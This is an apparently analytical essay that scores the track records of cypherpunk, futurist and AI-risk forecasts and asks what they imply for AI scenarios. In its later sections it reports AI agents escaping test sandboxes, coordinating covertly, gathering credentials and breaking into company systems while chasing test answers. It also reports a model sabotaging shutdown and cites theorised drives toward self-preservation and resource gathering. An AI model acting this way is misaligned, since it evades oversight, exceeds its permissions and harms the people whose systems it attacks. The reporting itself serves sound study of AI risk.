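Another comparison comes from *The track record of futurists seems fine*, for which Arb Research spent about eight weeks assessing forecasts by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein. It gathered 475 files, roughly a third of their nonfiction, and left out their stories. Contractors scored hundreds of forecasts and rated the difficulty of each from 1, for something already widely known, to 5, for something no existing trend suggested.

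Asimov and Clarke each got about half of their forecasts right when they looked at least 30 years ahead, and Heinlein got around 35 percent right. In 1964 Asimov correctly forecast that by 2014 only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on the screens of their phones. He wrongly expected cars to travel a foot or two above the ground. Karnofsky considered the overall record mediocre but far from hopeless.

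Luu's review, also from 2022, was much harsher. Luu took the futurists from a list on Wikipedia and gave Kurzweil 7 percent, the physicist Michio Kaku 3 percent, and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10 percent. The other five had made too few checkable forecasts to score. For comparison, Luu graded some people who were not professional futurists. Steve Yegge, a programmer who had worked at Amazon and Google, got 50 percent. The economist Bryan Caplan got 100 percent, mostly by betting against other people's rash predictions. But Luu chose this second group from memory, knowing they had done well.

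Several choices separate the two studies:

- **Whom to grade.** Karnofsky chose people who were famous for their stories. Luu's main group were famous for their predictions, and bold predictions attract more attention than cautious ones.
- **How to handle dates.** Most of the science fiction writers' forecasts had no deadline, so Arb usually assigned the average time span of the same author's dated forecasts. Kurzweil named years, which made his failures easier to see.
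- **How strictly to read the words.** Arb counted Heinlein as correct for forecasting that one continent-wide "electronic brain" would control all aircraft. When a reader objected, Arb changed the mark to "ambiguous", although the reader thought it a complete miss.
- **What counts as good.** Karnofsky admitted that there was no clear benchmark. He was impressed by a success rate of one half because many of Asimov's forecasts were far from obvious.

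Kurzweil's case shows how much the grading matters. Karnofsky cites two assessments of the predictions in Kurzweil's 1999 book. Of the predictions for 2009, about as many were false as were at least weakly true, but graders found 52 percent of those for 2019 flatly false. This is a poor record, but better than the 7 percent accuracy that Luu calculated from a different list.

The cypherpunks' result can resemble either group's, depending on how their forecasts are scored. Five of their nine forecasts, or 56 percent, earned full marks for outcome, which is close to Asimov's result. If a forecast also had to come true within five years of its deadline, only two succeeded, or 22 percent. With no extra time allowed, none did. Nine forecasts are also too few to show whether the cypherpunks were better forecasters than Heinlein. Even if the forecasts were independent, 5 out of 9 would be consistent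 with a true success rate anywhere from about 21 to 86 percent.

Confidence is a separate problem. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, who wrote a well-known book of forecasts about the year 2000, got about 45 percent right. The researcher Luke Muehlhauser read them as claiming 90 to 95 percent certainty, which would make them badly overconfident. May and Bell often wrote "inevitable". If someone had given all nine cypherpunk forecasts a 95 percent chance and only full marks counted as success, the average Brier score would be:

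(5 × 0.05² + 4 × 0.95²) / 9 ≈ 0.40

That is much worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50 percent every time. Dai and Szabo didn't claim such certainty, so the calculation mainly shows how much taking May's and Bell's language literally worsens the score.

### Why the technology changed less than expected

By 2012 cryptographers were asking what had gone wrong. *The crypto dream* (2012), a cryptographer's response to a talk by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, recalled the promise that cryptography would fundamentally change society. In *What Happened to the Crypto Dream?, Part 1*, Narayanan (2013) distinguished encryption for security from encryption for privacy. Encryption for security protects a card number sent to an online shop, for example, and the customer, the shop and the bank all want to keep thieves from reading it. But encryption for privacy often works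 against the interests of one of the parties.

Narayanan thought the cypherpunks' larger hopes had failed mainly because few people wanted them to succeed. Democratic governments rest at least roughly on the consent of the governed, so there is little demand for tools to undermine them. The more ambitious systems also needed many users before they were worth using. And encryption can't make a seller ship the goods or keep a thief from exploiting faulty software.

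This explanation fits the scores well. Encryption did best where everyone involved gained from it, and anonymous markets attracted people who had strong reasons to avoid the law. Legal pressure, the main alternative explanation, did matter for e-gold and privacy coins, but it can't account for DigiCash or Mondex, which banks cooperated with and which still found few customers. Narayanan was too dismissive of Bitcoin. In 2013 he wrote that it had had "essentially no societal impact", which ransomware alone has since made untrue.

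In *What Happened to the Crypto Dream?, Part 2* (2013), Narayanan gave a different explanation for the failure of everyday privacy tools. He blamed the incentives of companies that earned money from personal data, and designs that treated those companies as enemies when most users trusted them. He rejected the idea that nobody wanted the tools. He had led a project that let friends know when they were near each other without revealing their locations to the company running the service. Advertising such a service would probably make people suspicious, because the promise sounds impossible.

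Narayanan also argued that encryption would never suit consumer devices unless users could ignore the keys completely. WhatsApp's success three years later supports this. But it also shows that at least one large company was willing to give up access to its users' messages.

### May's own assessment

May lived to judge the results himself. In 2016 he spoke by video link to a hackers' congress in Prague. The description of his talk, *Thirty Years of Crypto Anarchy*, calls the prospects "bright". It lists widespread encryption, Tor, file sharing, Bitcoin and Ethereum among the expected technologies that had arrived, and nearly everything on that list belongs in the outcome column.

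May was much gloomier two years later in his last published interview, CoinDesk's *Enough with the ICO-Me-So-Horny-Get-Rich-Quick-Lambo Crypto* (2018). According to The Next Web's *Legendary cypherpunk declares cryptocurrency is failing its creators* (2018), he complained of greed, theft and bad programming, and said Bitcoin had been exciting because it bypassed controls, not as "just another PayPal". Exchanges were now checking passports and reporting suspicious customers, and he feared that the technology would help create a surveillance state. Popper (2018), in *Timothy C. May, Early Advocate of Internet Privacy, Dies at 66*, quotes him as saying he could not give "a ringing endorsement to where we are".

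May's two assessments are compatible, since the tools had arrived without most of the effects he wanted. But in the interview he put much of the blame on hype and on the companies that had taken over the business. He said less about his own assumption that people would want untraceable money once they could get it. Luu found that poor forecasters rarely examine their past errors seriously, and May examined his only in part.

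Epstein (2018), in *Tim May, Father of 'Crypto Anarchy,' Is Dead at 66*, asked whether the forecast of crypto anarchy was wrong or whether it was too early to tell. May died in December 2018, almost six years before his own 30-year deadline. Tax revenue reached a record in 2024, so "too early" is a weak defense of at least his tax forecast. In 2017 May was still optimistic. He told Epstein that the world was moving toward either an all-powerful state or an "anarchic-type system", with nothing in between. He had told McCullagh much the same thing 21 years earlier.

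## How far the record bears on AI scenarios

May's fork has a close counterpart in early writing about AI. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) quotes a 1999 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later did as much as anyone to spread the idea that advanced AI could kill everyone. Like May, Yudkowsky allowed for only two outcomes. He wrote that civilization would keep changing until people either created superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, or wiped themselves out, and he called these "the two stable states".

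The cypherpunks' record is evidence only about how often a certain kind of reasoning works, so May being wrong does not mean Yudkowsky must be. How much the record should count depends on how many separate tests it contains and how closely the two cases resemble each other.

### From a record to a hit rate

Suppose a group made *n* forecasts and *k* of them came true. Dividing *k* by *n* gives too extreme an answer when *n* is small, since a single success would make the group look infallible. The rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the 18th century, is more cautious:

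expected hit rate = (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

The rule assumes no prior information, so every hit rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely at the start. This is equivalent to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. For a group with six successes in eight forecasts, the chance that the next forecast of the same kind will come true is 7 / 10, or 0.70.

Forecasts that share premises provide less evidence than independent ones. If the average correlation among the eight is about 0.43, they carry only as much information as two independent forecasts. Six hits out of eight then count as 1.5 out of two, and the expected hit rate is 2.5 / 4, or about 0.63. This is only slightly lower than the rate for eight independent forecasts, but it is much less certain. With eight, there is a 95 percent chance that the true hit rate is between 0.40 and 0.93. With the equivalent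 of two, the range is 0.18 to 0.96, which rules out very little.

The table applies the rule to the cypherpunks' nine forecasts, counting only full marks as successes. The third column counts the nine as three, one for each main premise. The last column also allows for the differences between encryption and AI by counting each cypherpunk forecast as a quarter of a forecast about AI, a fraction chosen only for illustration.

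| | Full marks | As nine forecasts | As three | As three, each counted as a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 5 of 9 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Mechanism | 1 of 9 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Consequence | 0 of 9 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.36 |

Each discount moves the figures back toward 0.50, where the rule starts. The 0.36 therefore means that someone who knew only the cypherpunks' record would lower their estimate for a forecast about AI's effects on society from 50 to 36 percent, not that such a forecast has a 36 percent chance of coming true.

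Most people do know something else. If they start with a belief *m*, based on evidence worth *s* forecasts, they can use a more general version of the rule:

(*s* × *m* + *k*) / (*s* + *n*)

Suppose two people think there is a 30 percent chance that AI will have some large effect on society. One has only a vague impression, which carries as much weight as two forecasts, and the record lowers this person's estimate to 22 percent. The other has studied AI closely and has evidence that carries as much weight as 20 forecasts, so the record lowers this person's estimate only to 29 percent.

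### What the two groups have in common

Both groups started from what a technology could do and predicted what society would become, which is a common way to go wrong. *Futurism's Track Record*, which gives one reader's impressions of many old technology predictions, describes the same pattern that appears in the cypherpunks' scores. It finds that futurists are fairly accurate about what will be feasible, are often too optimistic about dates, and show little ability to predict long-term social consequences or which inventions will become popular products. Gwern, in *Timing Technology*, likewise thinks that people often foresee a technology but rarely its timing.

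This may be partly because experts on a technology apply one idea to subjects they know less well. Luu found that forecasters who relied on a few big ideas generally did badly, whether or not the ideas were correct. May was right that governments would fail to stop encryption, but he also needed to know how they collect tax. Someone could likewise be right that AI will outperform people at most tasks but wrong about the effect on wages or elections.

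The two groups also overlap through the Extropians. *A double feature on the Extropians* counts Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), among their prominent members. It also notes that by 1996 the Extropians had covered much of today's debate about AI and human extinction.

Some of their other forecasts were much worse than the cypherpunks'. A comment on *How and why to read Drexler on AI* cites a scoring of seven futurists' forecasts from 1995, in which Eric Drexler came last. Drexler had expected people to be able to upload their minds and revive bodies frozen after death by 2026. The overlap between the two groups makes the cypherpunks a more relevant comparison than, say, the inventors of the airship, but it also means that their records are not fully independent.

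### Where the cases differ

The cypherpunks wanted their forecasts to come true, so wishful thinking probably made them too confident. People who fear AI have no such motive, but they may still be biased toward expecting large effects. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor point out that many people become AI researchers because they already believe AI can change the world. They also think that giving a high probability of doom has become a way to show commitment in the AI safety community. Advocates and worriers can also be the same people. According to Garfinkel, the institute that Yudkowsky helped to found first set out to build advanced AI, because it considered this the only way to manage the dangers of nanotechnology.

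Money is a much clearer difference. May blamed some of the cypherpunks' delays on nobody paying for the work. Matthews (2026), in *The AI people have been right a lot*, puts investment in AI infrastructure on track for $650 billion to $700 billion in 2026. The cypherpunks' typical delay of more than ten years is therefore a poor guide to AI. But money doesn't guarantee customers. Banks paid for Mondex and other electronic cash and didn't find enough people to use it.

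AI also depends less than digital cash on other people adopting it, since a programmer can benefit from a model that nobody else uses. AI can therefore spread more easily, although changing how a whole company or hospital works still requires many people to cooperate.

The cypherpunks wanted their technology to weaken governments, so governments had an obvious reason to resist it. Governments have been much keener on AI, which they expect to make them richer and stronger. Some have restricted it, as the United States has done with controls on chip exports. But Kapoor and Narayanan argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium, and that rivals can match the leading models within months.

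Opposition to a harmful use of AI would be much broader than opposition to the cypherpunks' tools was, since nearly everyone would want to stop it. The cypherpunks' record gives some reason to think such opposition would succeed, because governments found ways around encryption and untraceable payment. But governments acted slowly, and American exchanges did not have to report their customers' sales until about 16 years after Bitcoin started. A response that slow was adequate for taxes but might not stop a fast-moving attack.

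On balance, the differences make the record a weak guide to whether and when advanced AI will arrive. The record is more useful for forecasts about AI's effects on society, because both groups predicted social effects in much the same way. A single discount for all four scores, such as the quarter in the table, is therefore too simple.

### Matthews's case for the worriers

A group's record on AI should count for more than anyone's record on encryption. Matthews, a former skeptic, makes this case. In 2015 he attended a conference of effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, where most conversations were about the risks of AI. In an article for Vox, he worried that speculation about a technology that didn't exist was distracting a movement that could help the world's poorest people.

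Matthews now considers this a serious mistake. He says he made it because he assumed that if AI were so important, computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be preparing for it, and because he was prejudiced against any argument that required many leaps of imagination. Meanwhile, people he met at the conference were staking their careers on AI. Chris Olah, then at Google, went on to co-found Anthropic, and Buck Shlegeris, then a programmer at PayPal, founded the AI safety group Redwood Research.

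Matthews's sample is better than it may look, because he noticed the group in 2015, before anyone knew how things would turn out, and so didn't choose it for its success. Hindsight may have influenced which individuals he names, since they later became prominent and he admits that he doesn't remember everyone he met. He also discloses that he now works for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk that has since changed its name.

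A greater weakness is that most of the group's successes depend on one premise, that AI would improve quickly. They therefore amount to perhaps one or two independent tests, however many forecasts they include. They also mostly concern outcomes, such as more capable systems and more investment, and the cypherpunks did well on outcomes too.

Matthews's conclusion is modest enough that this objection doesn't refute it. He still doubts forecasts of 30 percent annual economic growth but no longer dismisses them, and he cites the Extropians as a case where this kind of speculation went badly wrong. He defends taking the group's predictions seriously, which doesn't require accepting its estimates.

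henryaj's reply, *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, raises the possibility that the forecast helped bring about the danger it warned of. The cypherpunks also helped build what they forecast. Neither case shows that people who can build a technology can foresee its effects.

### Garfinkel's case against deference

Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, looks only at Yudkowsky and reaches a much less favorable conclusion. By 2022 Yudkowsky was publicly treating human extinction from AI as almost certain. Garfinkel argues that people should give this estimate no more weight than one from any other smart person who has spent a long time on the subject.

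His clearest example is that in 1999 Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology, in the form of machines that could build things atom by atom, to arrive by 2010 and, by default, to cause human extinction. Two years later Yudkowsky thought his own small team would probably develop AI beyond the human level by about 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with Hanson, he imagined a few programmers creating "a brain in a box in a basement" with little computing power. He thought it plausible that the economy could then grow by a factor of 10²⁰ in not much more than a week. Hanson placed more importance on computing power and data, and his view fits much better with how AI has since developed.

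These examples make a strong case because they involve the same person and the same kind of claim, that a new technology will soon kill everyone unless someone intervenes. Garfinkel also found gaps in the early arguments about AI. Those arguments usually relied on a very sudden leap in AI's abilities, which many researchers later found less convincing.

But Garfinkel deliberately picked bad predictions, and he says a fuller survey would look better. Yudkowsky was only about 20 when he made the nanotechnology prediction. The examples are therefore good evidence of overconfidence, but they can't be used to calculate a hit rate.

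Matthews and Garfinkel can both be right, because people who notice an important idea early may still be bad at estimating how likely its consequences are. Tim May saw sooner than most that encryption would matter, but his use of "inevitable" was worthless as a probability estimate. Someone who accepts both arguments would take the danger from AI seriously without adopting Yudkowsky's near-certainty.

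### Slow diffusion

In 2013 Narayanan blamed the failure of the cypherpunks' larger hopes mainly on a lack of demand. He and Kapoor also look beyond the technology itself in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which separates the invention of new AI methods from the development of products, their adoption by users and their spread through the economy. They argue that each stage has its own speed limit, so a breakthrough in the laboratory may take decades to transform the economy.

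Electricity is their main historical example. Nearly 40 years passed between Edison's first central generating station and a clear effect on productivity. Factories gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings around production lines and changed how people worked.

In a more recent example, the software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool appeared accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do only after suspecting an infection. Problems like this make hospitals cautious about new software.

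In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with at most 3.5 percent of working hours. People use AI far more now, so these figures mainly show that many people can try a tool without reorganizing their work around it.

Narayanan and Kapoor present slow change from AI as the most likely course. The cypherpunks' record supports this view, since even the technologies that arrived had smaller effects than expected. But slow effects can still become large, as Bitcoin's did once criminals used it for ransomware.

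*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a transformation can be slow and still differ in kind from earlier ones. This is a fair criticism of the word "normal", though it doesn't challenge the evidence that adoption takes time.

Slow adoption also gives much less protection against attacks than against sudden unemployment. In their later essay, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers don't have to wait for organizations to change how they work. One competent group of criminals may be enough. Their optimism about misuse therefore rests on a separate argument, that AI will help defenders at least as much as attackers if governments and companies invest in defense. An AI system could also cause harm before it has any customers, if it gets out of control while its developer is testing it.

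### Looking at AI directly

Many people would reply that researchers can now study AI itself, so nobody needs the cypherpunks' record to judge it. A reference class is a set of past cases used to estimate how likely a new one is, and it is most useful when direct evidence is scarce. In early 2025 astronomers estimated a 2 percent chance that the asteroid YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032. They settled the question by measuring its path more precisely, which made past false alarms about asteroids irrelevant. When Matthews wrote his skeptical article in 2015, the case for worrying about AI depended largely on abstract reasoning. Today researchers can test powerful systems, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deceptive behavior.

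The choice of reference class is also partly arbitrary. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) collects several reference classes for the risk of catastrophe from superhuman AI, while acknowledging that such AI would be unprecedented. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the usual candidates, including animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution, because none shows whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

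They also doubt that skill carries over from one subject to another. If someone with an excellent record of forecasting elections announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, that record would be no reason to believe the claim. By the same standard, May's mistakes about tax are no reason to dismiss a warning about AI.

Records are especially weak evidence of how well someone forecasts rare disasters. If an event has a one-in-a-million chance of happening and a forecaster says 1 percent, the forecast is 10,000 times too high, but on average it worsens the forecaster's Brier score for that event by only about 0.0001. In an example where forecasters judge events of every probability, Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that detecting such an error reliably would take around a trillion forecasts.

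Informed people disagree widely about the risk from AI. In a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent. The median among superforecasters, people with outstanding records on questions such as elections and wars, was 0.38 percent. Neither group's past scores can show which figure is more accurate.

Direct evidence should clearly outweigh the cypherpunks' record when we judge what AI systems can do. It is less decisive about the systems' effects on society, because those also depend on how people and institutions respond. The cypherpunks had direct evidence too. By 1994 anyone could try PGP or an anonymous remailer and see that it worked, but no one could learn from either whether shoppers would want untraceable money.

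Narayanan and Kapoor use past technologies to argue that AI will spread slowly, but they reject using reference classes to calculate the risk of extinction. These positions can be compatible, because a handful of past cases can suggest which obstacles to look for without being numerous or similar enough to provide a probability.

### Harm by an unforeseen route

The cypherpunks' low score for mechanism is a good reason not to trust their detailed explanations, but a much weaker reason to ignore a warning, because a predicted harm can still happen in a way the forecaster didn't foresee. Ransomware differed from the extortion May described, but hospitals and companies still lost money to it.

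Gwern points out in *Technology Forecasting* that pessimists often fix on one way for something to happen, find a difficult step and conclude that it never will, even though any other path would be enough. Suppose a particular story about an AI disaster has a 2 percent chance of coming true, and five other independent routes to the same harm each have the same chance. The probability that at least one happens is 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11 percent.

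Real routes are rarely independent, however. If all six require a capability that has an even chance of ever existing, and each route's 2 percent applies only once that capability exists, the total is below 6 percent. The argument can also become an excuse, since a forecaster can always suggest another route after the first one fails. To prevent this, the forecaster has to define the harm in advance and say which steps every route would share.

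The mechanism matters a great deal to anyone planning a defense. Key escrow, for example, would not have helped a company whose files a criminal had locked with ordinary software, but an offline backup would have, however the criminal got in. People who expected a few programmers in a basement to build AI might have watched small groups and missed the companies building enormous data centers.

The low score on consequences has no similar excuse, because a harm is itself a consequence. But most of the effects May wanted depended on ordinary people choosing to use his tools. Extortionists don't need their victims' consent, so the cypherpunks' poor record on consequences is weaker evidence against predictions of deliberate attacks than against predictions of changes that need public support.

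### Belief and preparation

An unlikely scenario can still deserve preparation if the harm would be large and the preparation is cheap. The basic test compares the cost of preparing with the loss it would be expected to prevent:

probability of the harm × size of the loss × share of the loss prevented

Suppose an AI-assisted attack has a 2 percent chance of happening and would cause $1 trillion in damage. Suppose also that a general defense, such as better backups and repair plans for hospitals and power grids, would cost $5 billion and prevent half the damage. The expected saving is 0.02 × $1 trillion × 0.5, or $10 billion, so the defense is worth buying even though the attack will probably never happen.

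The cypherpunks' record hardly affects this decision. Even if the 2 percent estimate were a vague impression, given only as much weight as two forecasts, the record on consequences would lower it to about 1.5 percent. The expected saving would still be $7.5 billion, and the defense is worthwhile unless the probability drops below 1 percent.

Suppose another defense costs the same but works only if the attack comes by the route that forecasters described. If they have about a one-in-four chance of being right about the route, close to the table's mechanism score of 0.27, the expected saving drops from $10 billion to $2.5 billion. This defense isn't worth buying, even though the attack is just as likely as before. The mechanism score therefore matters more for choosing a defense than for deciding whether to prepare at all.

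Narayanan and Kapoor object to using calculations like this for AI policy. They argue the probabilities have no solid basis, and that nobody can be sure whether some policies would reduce the danger or increase it. If extinction counts as an almost infinite loss, even a tiny probability can appear to justify any restriction. They also think a government shouldn't limit people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

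The example shows how much side effects matter. Suppose a policy costs $5 billion and saves an expected $10 billion, but does $10 billion of damage if the attack never comes, perhaps by leaving a few companies in control of AI. That damage is 98 percent likely, so the total expected cost is $14.8 billion and the policy is a bad choice. Narayanan and Kapoor fear this kind of damage from limits on who can build or release powerful models. But they admit that making powerful models widely available could make a superintelligence harder to control.

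They therefore prefer measures that would help however AI develops, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and mandatory reporting of serious incidents. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is another example, since it makes biological attacks harder whether or not the attacker uses AI. People who disagree about the probability of disaster can still agree on many of these measures. But none of them would help much against a superintelligence that had already escaped control, so someone who considers that likely will reasonably want more.

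More specific defenses can wait for better evidence about the route, if there will still be time to build them. In the example, the second defense becomes worthwhile once the forecasters have a more than 50 percent chance of being right about the route. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* predicts that the most useful forecasters will be people who keep updating their short-range beliefs and so help governments make small, timely changes, rather than visionaries with a long view.

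## Applying the same scores to AI scenarios

People who wrote about the dangers of AI before 2015 had almost no direct evidence, much like May in 1988. Some of their forecasts can now be checked, as can the first 20 months of *AI 2027*, a far more detailed scenario from April 2025. The four scores apply to both, although most of the predicted consequences are still in the future.

### What the early writers got right

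In 2026 Luke Muehlhauser asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, how well several early texts had held up. Claude judged that Yudkowsky's "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", drafted in 2006, was mostly right about the general nature of the problem but mostly wrong about the nature of the technology. It judged Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) the same way. "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, argued that AI systems with almost any goal would develop certain drives. Claude found that some of these drives had appeared, though in systems unlike the ones he expected.

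Muehlhauser didn't vet the assessments. Claude had information about how things had turned out, and it was assessing people close to its maker, Anthropic, whose head, Dario Amodei, took part in a 2013 conversation that Claude assessed. It is safer to check a single forecast.

Omohundro warned in his paper that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous without special precautions. It would resist attempts to switch it off, break into other machines, copy itself, and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety. It could do all this without malice, because a machine can't win at chess while it is switched off and wins more often with more computing power.

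The closest match so far is in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's own account of a break-in by its agents in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, and ran them in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have kept them off the internet. The agents got out, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to do this; they were looking for answers to their test questions, some of which may have had no solution. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other.

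OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately. In May, during earlier training, some of them discovered they could leave notes for one another in a shared software store, which became a message board. By July they were dividing up the work, and some collected passwords and access that might help the group even when their own task didn't need them. Other agents read the board and refused to take part. Much of the effort was pointless, because most of the agents already had the right answer but wrongly believed that the grading software would check how they had found it.

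Breaking into other machines and gathering resources are two of Omohundro's four behaviors. OpenAI doesn't describe the agents copying themselves to outside computers or resisting shutdown. But Palisade Research, which tests AI for dangerous behavior, found in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown program in 7 of 100 laboratory trials, despite instructions to allow the shutdown.

Omohundro's condition, "without special precautions", also held, because OpenAI ran the tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have. It later found that the instructions and software around the public version of ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack the systems it runs on. OpenAI's monitoring system didn't cover these tests. If it had, it would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before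 Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company also missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

The early writers did worse on mechanism, earning half marks. They mostly pictured one AI system improving its own code, and in Yudkowsky's best-known demonstration, from 2002, he played an AI that talked a human guard into releasing it. In 2026, many agents instead found flaws in ordinary software, without having to persuade a guard. But OpenAI blames the behavior partly on training that had rewarded cheating, and the early writers did foresee that kind of failure. Yudkowsky's 2006 draft includes a story, probably apocryphal, about a program that the army trained to spot tanks in photographs but that learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones instead.

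They may deserve less credit for the outcome than they seem to. A reader of Matthews's essay objected that films and novels had long since made the idea of dangerous AI familiar. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, released in 1968, the computer kills astronauts to avoid being disconnected. Omohundro added a reason to expect such behavior from a machine with a harmless goal, and that part of his forecast wasn't common knowledge.

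### AI 2027 after 20 months

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows OpenBrain, a fictional company whose AI systems take over more and more of its AI research. The systems kill nearly everyone in one ending, while in the other the developers slow down and keep control. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote an earlier scenario in 2021 about the years to 2026. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, his co-author Scott Alexander called it a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of what followed.

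The authors graded the first part of their scenario in February 2026, in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each number they compared actual progress with forecast progress:

pace = progress made / progress forecast for the same period

SWE-bench Verified, for example, tests whether a model can fix real bugs in software. The scenario forecast that the best score would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. It rose 2.5 points to 74.5 percent, about a fifth of the forecast gain. The financial forecasts were more accurate. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion forecast, although its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025 instead of June.

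The authors put overall progress at about 65 percent of the forecast pace. They averaged over categories because seven of the 15 separate predictions concern computing power, and they didn't want one subject to dominate. A plain average of the 15 gives 75 percent. The authors thought most of the qualitative predictions were on pace.

*AI 2027* placed the leap from automated coding to superintelligence in 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65 percent of that pace, the leap would start after about 32 months (21 / 0.65) and end after about 51 (33 / 0.65), so it would run from December 2027 to the summer of 2029. The authors expected it somewhat later still, because they thought growth in computing power and staff would slow.

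Two months later, in April 2026, *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* sorted 53 predictions by status. The tracker, by a consultant in Hamburg with no connection to the authors, listed 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as emerging and 9 as not yet testable. The first three groups add up to 27, or 51 percent.

That percentage depends heavily on how the predictions are counted. Only 14 of the 53, or 26 percent, had definitely come true. Excluding the 22 that were emerging or untestable, 27 of the remaining 31, or 87 percent, were doing well. The tracker also has no category for wrong predictions, so a failed one can only be marked "behind". The 53 predictions share premises, as May's did, so they amount to far fewer than 53 independent tests.

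In the tracker, most predictions about AI's abilities were running late, but those about security and government were on time or early. In the scenario, a model that is very good at finding security flaws appears in early 2027. Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws by the spring of 2026, about a year earlier.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) graded themselves again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and put the pace at 70 to 90 percent, up from 65 percent. Part of the rise may come from a change in the test, because they had dropped the old benchmark predictions, including the one for SWE-bench. Their largest error was about public opinion. The scenario predicted that AI would become a much bigger concern in a particular survey, but the result hadn't changed. They also called the section on mid-2026 "more of a miss",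 since China had apparently not merged its AI projects as the scenario predicted.

The verdict changed again in November. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and tentatively credited AI with 80 percent of the acceleration, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which would put reality five months ahead of the scenario. Their August model had given such a speed-up less than a 4 percent chance.

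The 1.7 figure depends heavily on METR's estimate of the overall acceleration. Taking 80 percent of the doubling on a logarithmic scale gives the same figure, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74. But METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and was 1.4 when it included other companies' models. The same calculation gives 1.08 to 2.3 for that range, and 1.3 with the other companies' models included. Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic removed most of the key evidence before publication, as METR acknowledges in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

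An outside check from the autumn of 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027*, had found reality only about a month behind. The five gradings look like this:

| When | Who graded | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | *Checking in on AI-2027* | About one month behind |
| February 2026 | AI Futures Project | 65% of the forecast pace |
| April 2026 | *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* | 27 of 53 confirmed, ahead or on track |
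| August 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | 70–90% of the forecast pace |
| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | AI-driven speed-up five months ahead |

Three of these come from the scenario's own authors, who have an interest in the result. The best support comes from FutureSearch, a forecasting company that studied the scenario's models before publication and concluded that superhuman coding would take longer than the scenario predicted. A year later, one of its forecasters wrote that many of the predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality.

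### Early or late

The cypherpunks were always late. AI forecasts have missed in both directions, and the direction depends a good deal on who was forecasting.

People who build or promote AI tend to predict dates that are too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) follows 12 prominent public predictions, five of which had been settled by August. One came true, and the other four, including Elon Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, gave dates that were too early. The site is anonymous and picks the "loudest" predictions, which are the most likely to fail.

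Professional forecasters have often made the opposite mistake and underestimated AI progress. In the 2022 tournament that asked about human extinction, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6 percent. Google DeepMind's model reached the gold standard in July 2025. The superforecasters' Brier score on that question is (0.023 − 1)², or about 0.95, where the worst possible score is 1. Forecasters in a later survey erred in both directions. They expected a score of 88 percent on SWE-bench by the end of 2025, when the true figure was 81 percent, but they underestimated the leading companies' revenue by about half, according to AI Futures Project.

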